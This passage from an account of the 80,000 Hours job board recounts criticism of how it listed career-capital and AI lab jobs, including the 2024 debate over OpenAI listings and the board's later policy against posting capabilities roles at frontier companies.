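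These omissions probably made labs look more important than staff thought they were. Dozens of openings on a lab's careers page are easy to list, but starting a doctorate or founding a research group involves no vacancy to post, even when 80,000 Hours would recommend it.

In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours admitted that between about 2017 and 2019 it had given its most engaged readers the mistaken impression that it focused only on AI. As an example, it quoted a November 2019 forum post that described 80,000 Hours as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety."

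Mayer had tested this in early 2020 with an informal poll. He asked several highly engaged members of the movement what they thought 80,000 Hours believed, then compared their answers with the staff's. The members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as it did. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the movement's labour to go into AI as it did. The sample was small, but casual users of the board had less information about the organisation's views than these members did.

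80,000 Hours didn't single out the board as a cause, and most of the remedies it described involved its other work. It released a podcast episode with Ben Garfinkel about doubts over effective altruism's focus on AI, and it published broader lists of problems and careers. It decided not to say bluntly that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because a similar article about earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) had pushed readers further than 80,000 Hours intended.

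Arden Koehler had described the same difficulty in 2019, while writing articles for 80,000 Hours under contract before joining the staff. In *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research that might help with job-search frustrations*, Koehler argued that correcting one group's misconception can create a new one among people who never had the first. By July 2022, 80,000 Hours thought its recent content had probably overcorrected and underemphasised AI.

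### The 2022 criticism

According to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* index page, Yonatan Cale published a criticism of the board's listing strategy on 21 September 2022. Cale had thought the board was a list of high-impact jobs, and had recently learned that staff also listed some jobs mainly for career capital, with no way for users to tell which were which. In Cale's Twitter poll, 55% of 140 respondents hadn't known this and thought it important. The other three answers got about 15% each, so around 70% hadn't known. The respondents were not a random sample of the board's users, but many presumably knew the movement well.

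Cale accepted that taking a harmful job might sometimes be right, but objected to sending other people into one without telling them. If staff listed a job because a good person could improve the employer from the inside, the advert wouldn't include that reason, and whoever took the job might help the employer do what it was already doing. Cale also wanted a public way to challenge listings, since the board offered only a private form.

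Kush Kan, the board's new product manager, replied that very few roles fit clearly into one category. Kan said the jobs that staff thought most impactful were also excellent for career capital, and that a great person could have a lot of impact even in a job that was mostly about building a career. This is a fair reason not to give each job two precise scores, but a weaker reason for having no label at all, since staff must have had some idea why they picked a product job at a big technology company.

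Kush agreed that 80,000 Hours hadn't communicated this well, and listed several changes.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Explain the reasons for listing roles in the FAQ | Already done when Kush replied, and still there in June 2026 |
| Mark the most recommended organisations and let users filter for them | Unclear, though by June 2026 users could sort roles partly by the staff's rating |
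| Rewrite the tagline | By July 2024 it was "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career" |
| Link listings to forum discussion of each employer | Unclear |
| Put a feedback form on the homepage | The FAQ had links to feedback forms in June 2026; the homepage is unclear |

The tagline arguably got worse. In September 2022 the top of the page told readers that some roles might only help them build career capital, and the later tagline left that out. But staff also introduced a "Career development" label for such jobs, and in September 2023 Cale said the criticism was mostly resolved.

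### The call to remove OpenAI

Another critic, Remmelt, was more worried about which lab jobs the board listed. He complained to staff privately in May 2023 and publicly in February 2024, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. He wrote that some of the jobs looked like policy lobbying or engineering support. He said staff removed one listing each time and otherwise referred him to their articles.

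The argument became much bigger in July 2024, when Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, called for removing every OpenAI job. Raemon argued that OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to the team working on the safety of superhuman AI, provided far less, and disbanded the team when its co-leader Jan Leike left. OpenAI had also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, which made it hard for outsiders to know what working there was like. Several former employees had said they no longer trusted the company to handle very advanced AI responsibly.

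Raemon thought some people might still do good at OpenAI, but only with unusual skill and a clear plan for resisting pressure from colleagues and managers. A job board is a bad way to find such people because it reaches readers who know little about the company and may take the job believing that 80,000 Hours has checked it for them.

Conor Barnes, who ran the board, had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. Staff had tightened their rules about a month earlier and now listed only OpenAI's security and direct safety jobs, a small percentage of its vacancies. Barnes still thought these jobs were worth doing. In his view, the world would be better off if nobody stole OpenAI's models, even if the company were reckless. He also believed talented people could do valuable safety research there even if management gave it less priority than capabilities.

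Raemon conceded the case for the security jobs was reasonable. The safety research jobs were harder to defend because doing so required trusting OpenAI's description of the work. One advert for an alignment researcher described the job as writing training code, running experiments and finding new uses of language models in alignment research. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that this was mostly capabilities work.

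Barnes looked at each team's stated purpose, which he didn't expect to be a straightforward lie. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it made its stated goal less focused on safety. Judging whole teams makes sense for a board whose staff often spend less than a minute on a vacancy. But a team could publish good research and still never get the computing power management had promised, and someone who joined because of a listing would find that out only after starting.

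One commenter defended the listings, arguing that OpenAI would fill these jobs anyway and that it was better to fill them with people who cared about safety. Raemon replied that OpenAI was good at hiring capable people and moving them into harmful work, so a talented recruit might make things slightly worse. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry much about the job board's decision. Raemon agreed that removing the jobs wouldn't put much pressure on the company, and was more concerned about what readers came to believe from the listings.

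A commenter called Elizabeth asked who would do good safety work at OpenAI and also need 80,000 Hours to tell them about the job. OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, and if most suitable people already knew about it, the listing's main effect might be to reassure people who had been hesitating. This is a strong point because it concerns the value of the listing, while everyone else was mostly arguing about the value of the job. It goes a little too far, though, since people can know a company well and still miss a vacancy there. The early DeepMind hire might have missed theirs without the board. Elizabeth made an exception for security specialists, who might never have thought of applying to OpenAI.

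Much of the remaining discussion was about whether a listing was an endorsement. Barnes said that the board didn't endorse organisations. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many readers would still see a listing as an endorsement, because 80,000 Hours clearly approved of most of the employers it listed. He suggested separate sections for employers it was happy to stand behind and for jobs that merely might be impactful. He would have changed his mind if a survey had found that fewer than 10% of users saw a listing as some endorsement of the employer, but there is no sign that anyone ran one.

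Habryka, who helps run the related forum LessWrong, was wary of hiding good jobs just because the employer was embarrassing. He compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which has to be willing to publish bad ratings. His draft warning compared working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company hoping to reduce the harm it does.

80,000 Hours kept the jobs listed and changed the warning twice. The original text referred vaguely to "news stories" about OpenAI's safety work. From 5 July, 80,000 Hours stated that it recommended specific positions at OpenAI but not necessarily others. By 8 August, staff had replaced "recommend" with "post" and added a note about concerns over the company's HR practices. Staff also changed a link on the OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic listings from one about the "considerations" of working at a leading lab to one about "concerns about doing harm". Raemon called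 this an improvement, but the warning was still much milder than Habryka's version and didn't mention the broken promise about computing power, which a safety researcher would especially want to know about.

The stricter rules in July 2024 applied only to OpenAI. Remmelt counted 33 Anthropic jobs on the board that month and objected that Anthropic was also competing to build more capable models. Raemon also opposed advertising Anthropic jobs but thought the case was less clear, and guessed that a warning might be enough for Anthropic or DeepMind.

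### The policy on lab jobs by 2026

80,000 Hours later adopted a broader rule. In forum comments that appear to date from after March 2025, Barnes wrote that its policy was not to post capabilities roles at any frontier company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models. Staff also tried to avoid listing jobs that were about safety in name only, and asked readers to report any that were on the board.

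Barnes also ruled out listing a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less damage in it than someone else would, which he considered "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". Staff would not list a job that someone would have to do badly in order to do good.

This is a change from Hilton's position in early 2024. The board would probably no longer list the job of the engineer who maintains a lab's training computers, however much she might learn from it. Safety, security and policy jobs at labs can still qualify. An operations job is harder to classify, because it isn't capabilities work but does help the whole company. The FAQ still says that a listing endorses the role and not the employer.

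Career capital has become the main reason for listing some jobs outside AI. When 80,000 Hours stopped posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change in July 2026, it kept the junior ones, partly because charities in these fields can teach habits of careful quantitative thinking that are useful in AI work. It acknowledged that it valued these jobs differently from the charities advertising them, because it hoped the people who took them would later move to AI, and it promised to make this clearer on the board. Cale looked at the board in August 2026 and again judged it misleading. Barnes has told Cale that the distinction isn't hidden, pointing to the "Career development" label and the FAQ.
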